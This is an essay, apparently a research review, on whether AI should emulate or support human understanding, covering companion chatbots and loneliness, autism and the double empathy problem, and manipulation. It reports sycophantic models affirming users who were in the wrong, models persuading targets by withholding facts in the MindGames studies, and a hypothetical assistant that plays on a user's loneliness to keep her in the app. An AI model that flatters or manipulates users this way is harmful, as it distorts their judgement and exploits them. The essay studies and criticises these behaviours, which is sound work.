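Much of what researchers have found inside language models places the user in a category and predicts from there, as Mia does when she talks of a midlife crisis. A chatbot that answers "It sounds as if you feel ignored" is closer to the Mia who only believes what she hears. But a model can also set out Ava's reasons so persuasively that they look good to anyone who reads them. Whether the model sees them as good depends on whether anything appears good or bad to it at all, which a false-belief test can't settle. Even if it does see them as good, that wouldn't give Ava the understanding she wanted from her spouse.

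The usual objection is that the recipient's feelings are what matter. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, acknowledge serious pitfalls but propose that AI's expressions of empathy could improve human welfare. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, later tested what people choose and how they feel afterwards. In four studies, participants chose between a human reply and an AI reply, always knowing which was which. In the first three, they imagined events such as a father's sudden death. In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives, and the researchers obtained replies to up to two of them from the sources the participants had chosen.

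Participants chose the human reply 57–62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard. On a seven-point scale, the difference was more than 0.8 in the first two studies, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. It fell to about 0.2 in the third study and was about 0.26 in the fourth. The third used human replies selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders.

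These results count against the claim that people can't feel understood by a machine, but less against Dishaw's view, which is about whether someone has been understood. The human replies came from strangers, so the studies can't show how AI compares with a spouse or a brother. Participants also rated only replies from the source they had picked, and they may have picked AI for situations where they expected it to do well.

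Another defence of human empathy is that it takes effort, which shows the recipient that she matters. Wenger and colleagues found that perceived effort made people feel more heard, but participants thought more effort had gone into the AI replies. They may have been judging the text as if a person had written it. If so, their impression of effort was mistaken, and people who value effort as a sign of care have a reason to object to a machine that creates this impression so easily.

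### Caring for someone in return

For Lott and Hasselberger, friends care about each other's good for its own sake, know and welcome that care, and share part of their lives. Software, they argue, has no good of its own, because what counts as its doing well depends on what people want from it. Someone who understands what a chatbot is therefore can't sensibly care about its good for its own sake, and so can't be its friend, however well it treats her.

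They cite two defenders of such relationships. The roboticist Kate Darling points out that people love their pets without being loved as equals, and expects robots to become another kind of companion. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker describes "e-friendship", in which the affection goes only one way. But a dog can be hungry or frightened, so its owner has something to care about. The comparison with pets fails unless AI systems also have needs. Reinecke, Earp and colleagues (2025) assume AI systems won't have needs for the foreseeable future, but add that people may act as though AI has desires even while saying it doesn't.

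Users of companion apps often fit this description. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), some users of the companion app Replika felt morally responsible for their chatbots. One man doubted that his chatbot was alive but said deleting the app would feel like "killing it". All the users also recognised gaps that only people could fill. One said that going for walks in the park with a companion wasn't the same as holding hands with a human being.

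Lott and Hasselberger have a good argument against selling AI as a friend. It hardly applies to a system like Mara's assistant, which can infer her feelings without asking her to care about it.

### Texting a person and texting a chatbot

The most direct comparison of human and AI company comes from Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three activities every day for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others texted Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. All completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and on day 15.

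Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who texted Sam ended up about as lonely as those who kept a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), chatting with Sam improved students' mood more than writing in the journal, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that texting Sam lacked the chance to give something back, which fits Lott and Hasselberger's view of friendship. However, the experiment didn't test the effect of that chance separately, so other explanations are possible.

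Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, mentions that another student can invite someone to a study group or a campus event. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details when the study ended. She also reports two limits: the human pairs had met briefly in person before texting, and most participants weren't very lonely to start with. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier sessions.

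De Freitas also describes his own experiments, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than watching videos or writing in a journal. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't accumulate. These findings are compatible with the students' results, because a conversation can relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it weeks later. De Freitas measured how people felt around each session, while Li and colleagues measured how lonely the students were after two weeks.

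Neither set of experiments tested whether chatbots displace time with people. The researchers decided whom each student would text, so the trial shows that Sam was a poor substitute for a fellow student, but not that students with access to Sam would talk to people less. Suppose an hour with a friend does Mara 10 units of good and an hour with a chatbot does her 3. She gains from the chatbot as long as each hour with it replaces less than 18 minutes with friends. The trial is evidence about the relative benefit of each kind of conversation, but the argument for limiting AI to supporting people also depends on how much time with friends the chatbot replaces.

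Evidence about displacement is much weaker. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which a third had chosen AI over a person for a conversation about something important or serious. But those teenagers may also have talked to someone, or had nobody they were willing to tell. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which studied teenagers who rely heavily on AI companions, concludes that companions can supplement human connection but can also replace offline conversations when they are easier to reach than people.

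Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the texting trial, surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* presents their study under the heading "Lonelier with chatbots". Folk told 404 Media that the relationship between chatbot use and loneliness ran in both directions, but cautioned against calling it a spiral because other changes in people's lives could affect both. De Freitas says research on substitution is so limited that rigorous studies are urgently needed.

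The displacement premise is weakest for people who have nobody to turn to. Lott and Hasselberger quote a Replika user who had lost most of his relatives and whose friends had moved on. The quotation comes from the company's advertising, but there are certainly people in his position. If someone has no company to lose, the chatbot displaces none, and any relief is a gain. Dunn accepts that AI companions might be valuable for isolated people such as elderly adults. De Freitas mentions a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. They may have been wrong about the cause, but it would be reckless to dismiss what they said.

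One reply is that other people could often relieve a person's isolation. Freeland Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, remarks that humans make better companions "only if we ask people to show up". The researchers in the trial paired the students and told them to write every day. A university or a local council could do the same at little cost, and an AI like Georgia Tech's SAMI could help with the matching. This is a good reason to try pairing people before offering them a chatbot, but not to take the chatbot away from someone for whom nobody has arranged anything, or who is awake and distressed at three in the morning.

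### Advice that sides with the user

Asking AI for advice about a quarrel is close to using it for support, since the user wants help dealing with another person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that such advice can make matters worse. Their concern is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm its user's views, actions or self-image more than is warranted.

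They first measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta affirmed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the posters' actions in 51% of the Reddit cases and the potentially harmful actions in 47% of the statements.

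Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, because the human rate for the forum posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. If so, the reported gap of 48 points for ordinary advice, where people affirmed 39% of actions, would put the models at about 87%.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects. (A 2025 preprint covered two of them, with 1,604 people.) In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that was either affirming or critical. Ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7, and the table shows the average after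 affirming replies minus the average after critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may explain part of the effect, but didn't test it separately.

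Replies in a machine-like tone influenced these judgements as strongly as warm ones did. Participants who thought they were reading an AI's advice trusted it less but were just as influenced by it. Removing human-like manners, as the precautionary essay recommends, would therefore not have solved this problem.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effects of affirmation and criticism, and some of the change may come from participants who softened after being told they were wrong. In the third experiment, nobody could check who had been in the right, and a person who has done nothing wrong may be correct to feel surer of it after good advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement, because outsiders had agreed that the user was at fault. However, their verdict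 reflects the norms of one forum dominated by Americans.

A defender of support can reply that sycophancy is a fault in these particular systems, since the critical model also gave advice, and people who received it were more willing to make peace. That is fair, and it suggests that a support tool should have to represent the absent person's side. But participants rated the affirming replies higher and said they were about 13% more likely to return for similar advice. A company that judges its support tool by user ratings could easily end up with one that tells Mara she is right about Jonas.

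### Suspicion that AI wrote the message

Tools that suggest wording have a different weakness, which is that they may make the recipient think less of the sender. "Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships" (Jess Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments on the short replies that messaging programs offer at a click. These suggestions made conversations faster and their language more positive, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using the suggestions rated that partner more negatively. The suspicion may not have caused the poor ratings, since people might be quicker to suspect someone they already find cold.

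In later experiments, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues showed people identical messages attributed to either a person or an AI. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, according to a Hebrew University summary (2025), readers found the messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Readers who suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped with a supposedly human message found it less empathic and supportive.

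If Jonas received an unusually graceful note from his sister, he might wonder whether she had written it herself, and it would lose some of its warmth. If AI had helped her and he didn't suspect it, part of the note's effect would depend on his not knowing. Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, observes that ethicists have paid less attention to AI that mediates between people than to people's relationships with AI itself. An ethical case for limiting AI to supporting people has to address mediation too.

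The premise that supporting tools increase understanding therefore holds best for tools that leave the wording to the user. If a coaching tool helps Mara notice what she has assumed but lets her write the message herself, however clumsily, Jonas has no reason to doubt that the words are hers.

### Advice about an absent brother

The remaining premise, that support avoids the modelling that raises ethical concern, often doesn't hold, as Mara's request shows. When an assistant says "Perhaps he hasn't seen it," it attributes a possible state of mind to Jonas. If Mara asks whether a joke would help, the assistant has to predict how Jonas would take a joke from her about this subject this week. That requires a model of him, which the assistant can build only from the account of someone who is annoyed with him.

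To correct for Mara's annoyance, the assistant needs a model of her as well. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 that Jonas is angry and 0.8 that he hasn't seen the invitation. Mara then says, "He's ignoring me." If he were angry, she would say this with probability 0.9. If he hadn't seen the invitation, the probability would depend on her temperament. It might be 0.6 if she feels slighted easily and 0.1 if she rarely does.

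Easily slighted: (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.27

Rarely slighted: (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.69

After the same complaint, anger is still unlikely in one case but is the better explanation in the other. To treat Jonas fairly, an assistant has to estimate how his sister tends to judge people, which is the sort of inference the support option was supposed to avoid.

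A designer could tell the assistant to discuss only Mara's feelings. That would protect Jonas's privacy, but it would also produce advice like the affirming replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which tended to leave out the other person. To support Mara well, the assistant needs to make some attempt to imagine what Jonas thinks. So the more a designer does to satisfy the premise that support improves understanding, the less the design will usually satisfy the premise that support avoids modelling minds.

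The best reply in favor of limiting AI to support is that the system could encourage Mara to ask Jonas himself about the invitation. It would then need to know very little about him, and his answer would reveal any mistake it made.

This is the right approach for a missed invitation. It works less well when the other person won't or can't answer, or when asking is risky. Jonas might see the new message and still be too embarrassed to mention the train fare. An employee who wonders whether her manager plans to dismiss her may not want to reveal the worry by asking. Even a friendly question could endanger someone deciding how to reply to a violent former partner. Someone trying to make sense of a quarrel with a parent who has died can't ask the parent about it. In such cases the adviser has to reason about the absent person or decline to help with the main question.

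The system could also invite Jonas into the conversation. As a user, he could reject what Mara had said about him and correct the system's picture of him. But the system would now be modelling two people instead of one, and each might tell it things in confidence. Suppose Jonas explains privately that he can't afford the ticket. If the system suggests that Mara offer to pay, she may guess why, but if it says nothing, it prolongs a misunderstanding it could end. Including Jonas makes the system's inferences fairer and easier to check, but it doesn't reduce how many the system makes.

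### Three questions about any design

Designers can't settle the ethical questions by choosing support over emulation, because support also depends on modelling minds. It is more useful to ask what each feature infers, about whom, and who acts on the inference. The table applies these questions to things an assistant might do for Mara.

| What the assistant does | What it infers | About whom | Who acts on it |
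|---|---|---|---|
| Softens her draft without telling her | She is hurt and expects a refusal | Mara | The assistant |
| Asks whether the invitation arrived | She has assumed that it did | Mara | Mara, by checking |
| Tells her how he will take a joke | His mood and his view of her | Jonas | Mara |
| Sends the invitation again by itself | He missed it | Jonas | The assistant |
| Holds a joint conversation | What each believes about the other | Both | Both of them |

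The hidden softening is emulation, and telling Mara how Jonas will take a joke is support by most definitions, but the softening is easier to correct. The assistant could show Mara the change, explain that it thought she sounded hurt, and let her undo it. Being equally open about its prediction of Jonas's reaction would help much less, because Mara doesn't know what he is thinking either, and he isn't there to correct the assistant.

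## Whose way of understanding others counts as human

Suppose Jonas is autistic. He finally sees Mara's message and replies, "I didn't see it. Saturday is fine." Mara may find this cold, and an AI trained on how most people write may label it cold too. But Jonas may just be answering her question. A system that infers feelings needs a standard for what a short reply means, and a system that coaches people needs one for what a good reply looks like, and both standards have to come from somebody's way of dealing with people.

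### The case for abandoning the concept

In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) argue that social robotics researchers should give up the concept of theory of mind, partly because of its history. In the 1980s, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues argued that autistic children lack a theory of mind, and other researchers then used this supposed deficit to work out what everyone else has. Elmadagli and Renoux call this reasoning circular because it infers that an ability exists from children who are said to lack it. The idea also spread to engineering, where one roboticist described robots as "generally autistic" and proposed to cure them.

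They also object to the tests. When autistic children get better at false-belief tests, their parents and teachers don't rate them as better adjusted socially. Many autistic people pass such tests, and some non-autistic people fail them. Success also depends on language. Deaf children whose deaf parents sign to them develop theory of mind at the usual age, while deaf children in hearing families without fluent signers tend to develop it late. Roboticists mostly study Western, educated, non-autistic people, so a robot with "social intelligence" would probably have that group's social habits.

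The historical argument is overstated, because Premack and Woodruff's earlier definition doesn't depend on anyone's deficit. The evidence about the tests is stronger, although parents and teachers may rate children more highly for behaving like the majority. Elmadagli and Renoux also want to keep more than their conclusion suggests. They agree that robots need to take other people's perspectives and track false beliefs, and would have researchers study each skill under its own name. In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, LaCroix (2023) is harsher and calls theory-of-mind research on autism pseudoscience.

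Psychologists who keep the concept of theory of mind have changed how they measure it. Elmadagli and Renoux acknowledge that later researchers replaced the single pass-or-fail test with sets of tasks, tested larger and more varied groups of children, and also studied infants and adults. Van der Meulen and colleagues also keep the concept but treat it as the product of many processes that vary with the task, the situation and the person. A hospital robot might need to work out what a patient wants, notice that she is reaching for something, and detect a lie about whether she took her medicine. They see no reason to expect one "theory of mind module" to do all three.

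Better tests can resolve the complaint about false-belief scores, but researchers can still score the majority's answer as the right one. This is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. Jonas is usually the best person to ask whether he is annoyed, since that is a fact about him, but whether his reply was warm enough depends on whose manners are the standard. Researchers can still use "theory of mind" to mean answering the first kind of question correctly, provided they check the answers with the person concerned and not with a panel of observers.

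### Misunderstanding in both directions

Observers often misunderstand autistic people. The autistic scholar Damian Milton based a different account of autism on this, which he called the "double empathy problem" in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012). A later definition, quoted in *The social self*, describes the problem as "a breakdown in mutual understanding (that can happen between any two people)", which is more likely when their dispositions differ greatly. On this view, Mara's failure to understand Jonas is as much part of the problem as his failure to understand her. Milton adds that the breakdown may seem worse to the non-autistic person, who isn't used to it.

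Several experiments support the neglected half of this claim, that non-autistic people also misunderstand autistic people. *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) showed members of the public clips of people recounting emotional events. Viewers found it significantly harder to follow the strength of the narrator's emotions, especially happiness and sadness, when the narrator was autistic. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023), 102 non-autistic students watched pairs of strangers get to know each other. The students tended to rate non-autistic people and their conversations highest. Such studies show that misunderstanding is mutual, but not that it is equally severe on both sides.

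Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, call the theory poorly conceptualised and argue that researchers confuse it with many other things. In The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, they add that the research concentrates on autism and neglects other differences, such as gender. Bollen and van Grunsven, in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that mainstream autism research urgently needs an alternative. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because supporters have cited evidence about several different things: liking someone, feeling what they feel, guessing what they think and remembering what they said.

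### Passing a story along a chain

*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known evidence, an experiment on remembering what someone said. As in the game of telephone, one person heard a story and retold it to a second, who retold it to a third, and so on, while the researchers counted how many details survived. The 72 participants were placed in chains that were entirely autistic, entirely non-autistic, or alternated between the two groups. As the double empathy problem predicts, the autistic and non-autistic chains passed on the story equally well, but the mixed chains lost details faster and their members reported less rapport.

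Five years later, Crompton, Foster and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas (*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, 2025). In each chain, six people passed on a fictional story and a factual account. The researchers had published in advance their prediction that the result would be the same, but this time the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data favoured a model that ignored the type of chain over one that included it, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual one, which is positive evidence against a difference rather than just a failure to find one. Autistic chains did lose details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic chains, which the researchers had not predicted.

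The results for rapport were also mixed. On a scale from 0 to 500, people telling the story in non-autistic chains rated rapport 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. So having an autistic partner didn't give autistic people the advantage the researchers had expected from the theory. Listeners rated rapport about 20 points higher when they knew whether their partners were autistic.

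Crompton and colleagues suggest that differences in age, gender and ethnicity, which were greater in the new sample, may have mattered more than autism. Younger autistic participants may also have been masking, or hiding autistic traits to fit in. This could have made the mixed chains run more smoothly while putting a strain on the people doing it, but the researchers didn't measure masking. All the participants lived in Western countries and communicated by speech.

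The replication strengthens the evidence that autistic adults can pass information to each other accurately, which is hard to reconcile with a general deficit in communication. It also weakens the claim that information gets lost between autistic and non-autistic people. The case for the double empathy problem now depends more on studies of emotions and first impressions. Retelling a story was always a limited test of the idea, since a listener can repeat what happened without working out what the teller thinks or feels.

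### Differences between cultures

People from different cultures can misread each other in similar ways. Reginald Adams and colleagues reported in 2010 that Japanese and American students judged mental states from photographs of eyes more accurately when the eyes belonged to someone from their own culture. In a 2009 study by Rachael Jack and colleagues, East Asian viewers sorting standard photographs of facial expressions were more likely than Western viewers to confuse fear with surprise and disgust with anger. The East Asian viewers looked mainly at the eyes, while the Western viewers looked at the whole face. If the photographs had shown expressions that differ mostly around the eyes, the Western viewers might have seemed to have the deficit.

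Children also learn about minds in different orders. Henry Wellman and colleagues found in 2006 that American and Australian children usually understand that people can hold different beliefs before they understand that someone may not know something. Children in Beijing usually learn these in the reverse order. A test that treated the American order as normal would rate many Chinese children as ahead in understanding ignorance and behind in understanding differences in belief.

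These studies show that skill at reading one group may not carry over to another, though they don't show that people in different cultures have different kinds of theory of mind. This matters for language models because, as Holmov and colleagues found, they tend to default to treating users as European until given information to the contrary.

### Reading an autistic person by the majority's cues

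An emulating system has to infer what people feel from their behaviour, and the same behaviour can mean opposite things in different groups. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, non-autistic pairs have more rapport when they look at each other and give small signs of listening, such as nodding. In autistic pairs, less of this behaviour predicts more rapport. A system that judged rapport by counting nods would therefore rank the autistic pairs in roughly the wrong order.

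Jonas's reply shows how such an error gets into a calculation. Suppose the assistant starts with a 0.2 probability that he is annoyed, and that most people write this curtly with probability 0.8 when annoyed and 0.2 when not. Jonas does it with probability 0.8 in either mood.

Using most people's habits: (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5

Using Jonas's habits: (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.16 ÷ 0.80 = 0.2

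A short reply from Jonas isn't evidence of anything. An assistant that assumed he writes like most people would tell Mara there was an even chance he was annoyed. Better reasoning wouldn't correct this estimate, because the arithmetic is right but the assumption about his habits is wrong. Reading a few of his earlier messages would help much more.

Telling the system that he is autistic may not solve the problem, because the system can then treat him as an average autistic person. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six language models to requests for advice, such as whether a tired worker should join colleagues for drinks. In some requests, the user mentioned being autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised these users to decline social invitations 74% of the time, compared with 16% when the user didn't mention autism.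 Across the six models, such advice was about 2.4 times as common when the user mentioned autism. Most of the models also more often advised these users against dates, confrontations and new experiences. Newer models may behave differently.

The shift doesn't prove that the advice got worse, since a tired autistic worker may have a better reason than most to go home. The 11 autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the shift. One was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said of the cautious advice, "It's not helping you be you". Some judged the advice less harshly after reading the models' explanations. This is a little worrying, because a considerate explanation can make a stereotype look like personal advice.

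Most of them would still tell a model that they were autistic, but some preferred to describe particular traits. The calculation about Jonas shows why describing traits is a good idea. "I'm autistic" doesn't specify which assumptions the model should change, while "I write short messages even when I'm happy" corrects the relevant one.

In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026), Park, Beltran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini simulate a group task 120 times, playing four people, one of them autistic. The model tended to portray the autistic character as struggling and the others as responsible for making allowances. Park and colleagues propose designing models around the double empathy problem, so that the models treat a misunderstanding as something both people have to deal with.

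### Teaching only one side to adapt

Tools that support social interaction can adopt the majority's standard more openly, by teaching it. *SocialWise* (Tang, 2026) describes a program in which autistic users practise situations such as ordering food or joining a group, and get feedback on their tone and phrasing. Someone who finds ordering food stressful may well want this. But if all such tools train autistic people, as Superpower Glass did, they do nothing about how non-autistic people misunderstand autistic people. A coach might teach Jonas to add "Thanks so much for thinking of me!" Mara would be pleased, but she would still not know what he sounds like when he is happy to come.

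Autistic people already use chatbots for this kind of translation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts about autism and ChatGPT. One user had ChatGPT turn an angry complaint about three ignored requests into a calm note asking a colleague to take the lead on the problem. Users also pasted in confusing messages to find out what the senders meant. But one user came to run every email through ChatGPT and called the result "the ultimate masking", because colleagues were no longer really dealing with the sender. People choose what to post, so the posts don't show how common either experience is.

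*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that trains non-autistic people, whereas such programs usually train autistic people. An advisory board of autistic people helped design it. Users chat with an AI character who is direct and takes language literally. If a user asks, "Is there a way to speed up a vision model?", the character may ask whether they want a yes or no, or a list of methods. The program then explains the ambiguity and suggests a clearer question.

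After using it, 12 participants agreed strongly that autism is a social difference that other people need to understand, averaging 6.4 on a seven-point scale. But one thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average", which is close to the stereotype the program was meant to correct. Most thought the portrayal was accurate, although only three had reported in-depth knowledge of how autistic people communicate. The study didn't test whether anyone later understood a real autistic person better. Still, a tool like this could teach Mara to take "Saturday is fine" as a yes.

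### Advice that users liked and a professional doubted

An early study shows how hard it is to define good social advice. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic people ask two chatbots about difficulties at work. One ran on GPT-4 and the other was secretly a person. Nine participants preferred GPT-4. They liked its clear structure, its speed and the chance to ask in private, and several had nobody else they could rely on for such advice. The person often asked follow-up questions, which most participants found tiresome. GPT-4 tended to assume the missing facts and answer at once, which made some participants trust its advice less.

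The researchers then showed the answers to a counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic students. She thought some of the advice was excellent, such as keeping written records of a conflict with a supervisor. But she worried about advice to be "approachable", because it didn't explain how, and the usual methods include eye contact, which many autistic people find difficult. GPT-4 also tended to write as if a difficult meeting would go well, which left users unprepared for a refusal.

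The counsellor also objected when GPT-4 told people to embrace their unique qualities, because some of her clients had got into trouble for doing that. She thought the advice ignored what would happen to a particular person in a particular workplace, so she was not simply asking users who want to be themselves to conform.

Jang and colleagues consulted only one counsellor and didn't follow the participants back to work, so their study can't show whose judgement was better. Users are in the best position to say whether advice is clear and whether they can bear to follow it, but an experienced counsellor may well be better at predicting how a supervisor will react. An assistant could treat these questions separately, telling Jonas that his sister might find "Saturday is fine" cold and that there is nothing wrong with writing it. He could then decide whether to add a warmer line or tell her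 that this is how he writes when he is pleased.

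## Manipulation of users and of the people they deal with

An assistant that can recognize how Jonas writes when he is pleased can help Mara understand him, but it can also help her manipulate him. The company that runs the assistant can also use what the assistant infers about Mara to manipulate her. The experiments so far suggest that this risk depends more on the goals developers give a system than on how well it reads people, which is what critics usually blame.

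### What counts as manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons openly, and works only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around the person's ability to reason, or weakens it. They treat deception as the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion instead takes options away.

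Suppose Mara wants Jonas to come to dinner. If she tells him that their favourite aunt will be there, she is giving him a reason. If Mara knows the aunt isn't coming, she is deceiving him. If she threatens to tell their parents about his debts, she is coercing him. If she lists every meal she has ever cooked for him until he feels too guilty to refuse, most people would say she is manipulating him, even if the list is accurate.

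Philosophers disagree about what makes all such cases manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys their accounts, and three of them bear closely on AI. A hard case helps to compare them. Mara has finished her note to Jonas. The assistant has inferred that she is lonely, and that lonely users stay longer when it asks about their past. So it asks, "Before you send it, what were the two of you like as children?" instead of telling her that the note is ready. It has said nothing false, and she can close the app whenever she likes.

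Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Mara can see the question but not why the assistant asked it, so by this definition it is manipulating her. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even when they are obvious. If the assistant wrote "Please don't go, I'll miss you," Mara would see that the message was meant to keep her from leaving, but it might influence her even more than the question does.

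Joel Rudinow's account also covers the plea. He holds that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness, and loneliness could be one. Exploiting a weakness is hard to distinguish from responding to it. An assistant that said "You sound lonely. Would you like to ring Jonas instead?" would also be acting on her loneliness, but she could judge the suggestion on its merits.

Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator's fault is indifference. The manipulator uses whatever method works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do what he wants. If the assistant would have asked about Mara's childhood even if she had a good reason to stop, such as an early shift the next day, then her reasons had no effect on what it did. On Klenk's account, the question and the plea are manipulative but the suggestion to ring Jonas is not, which seems right.

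With Klenk's account, we also don't have to decide what software intends. The encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of an interface and keeps those that prolong use. It could end up with tactics that we would call manipulative in a person, although nobody chose them. However, Klenk's account may cover too much. People who dress up for an interview hope to make an impression that gives the employer little real reason to hire them, and hardly anyone calls that manipulation. The account is still the most useful of the three for judging software because designers can test for indifference. They can change the user's reasons, keep everything else the same and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

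Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. In one of the entry's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend may well be justified, though an honest method would have been better. Likewise, an assistant that manipulated a suicidal user into talking until help arrived would have an excuse that an app trying to keep Mara using it longer in the evening lacks.

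### Persuasion without a model of the person

The argument that theory of mind makes AI manipulative has three premises:

1. Manipulating people requires a model of their minds.
2. A better model makes the manipulation more effective.
3. Developers, or the training methods they use, reward manipulation.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a game called MindGames that bears on the claim that a manipulator needs a model of the target. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about, which makes nine facts. The target doesn't know four of them at the start. Revealing two of those four would persuade the target, but revealing all four would lead the target to choose a proposal the persuader doesn't want. The persuader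 must therefore withhold relevant facts to win, which makes the game closer to manipulation than to honest argument.

In the original version, the target was a program that followed its assigned values strictly, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. Against this target, saying more is no substitute for knowing what to say. A persuader who discloses facts at random has to hit both useful facts and avoid the two that spoil the case. After n disclosures, the chance of success is

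P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoilers, and the bracketed term is the chance of then disclosing both useful facts. The result peaks at only 7.5%, with six disclosures.

When the persuaders had to find out for themselves what the target knew and valued, 124 human participants won 29% of their games, while OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than chance. When the researchers supplied that information, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for the later model o3, which won 6% of games without the information and 65% with it. Both models used a description of the target's mind very well but did badly when they had to form one themselves. In the games without that information, o3 asked about the target's knowledge and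 values 4.7 times on average, compared with 6.1 times for people, and disclosed about twice as many facts.

The results were different when people replaced the program and chose according to their own views. Without any information about them, o3 won 43% of its games, compared with 37% for human persuaders, a difference that could be due to chance. In each game, it asked about the target's knowledge or values less than once on average and disclosed about five facts. o3 won 66% of all its games against these targets, but the researchers estimate that its messages would have persuaded the strict program in only 12%. People volunteer information and can be persuaded to change what they care about.

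So a system can influence people while making little effort to find out what they think, which means manipulation does not require a model of the individual. It does require some knowledge of people in general. A guilt trip works only on creatures that feel guilt, so a system that uses one has to have learned that people generally do. Designers can also supply what o3 lacked. *ToMAP* (2025) describes an AI persuader with separate components that predict the other side's attitude and counterarguments.

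### Whether personal information makes AI more persuasive

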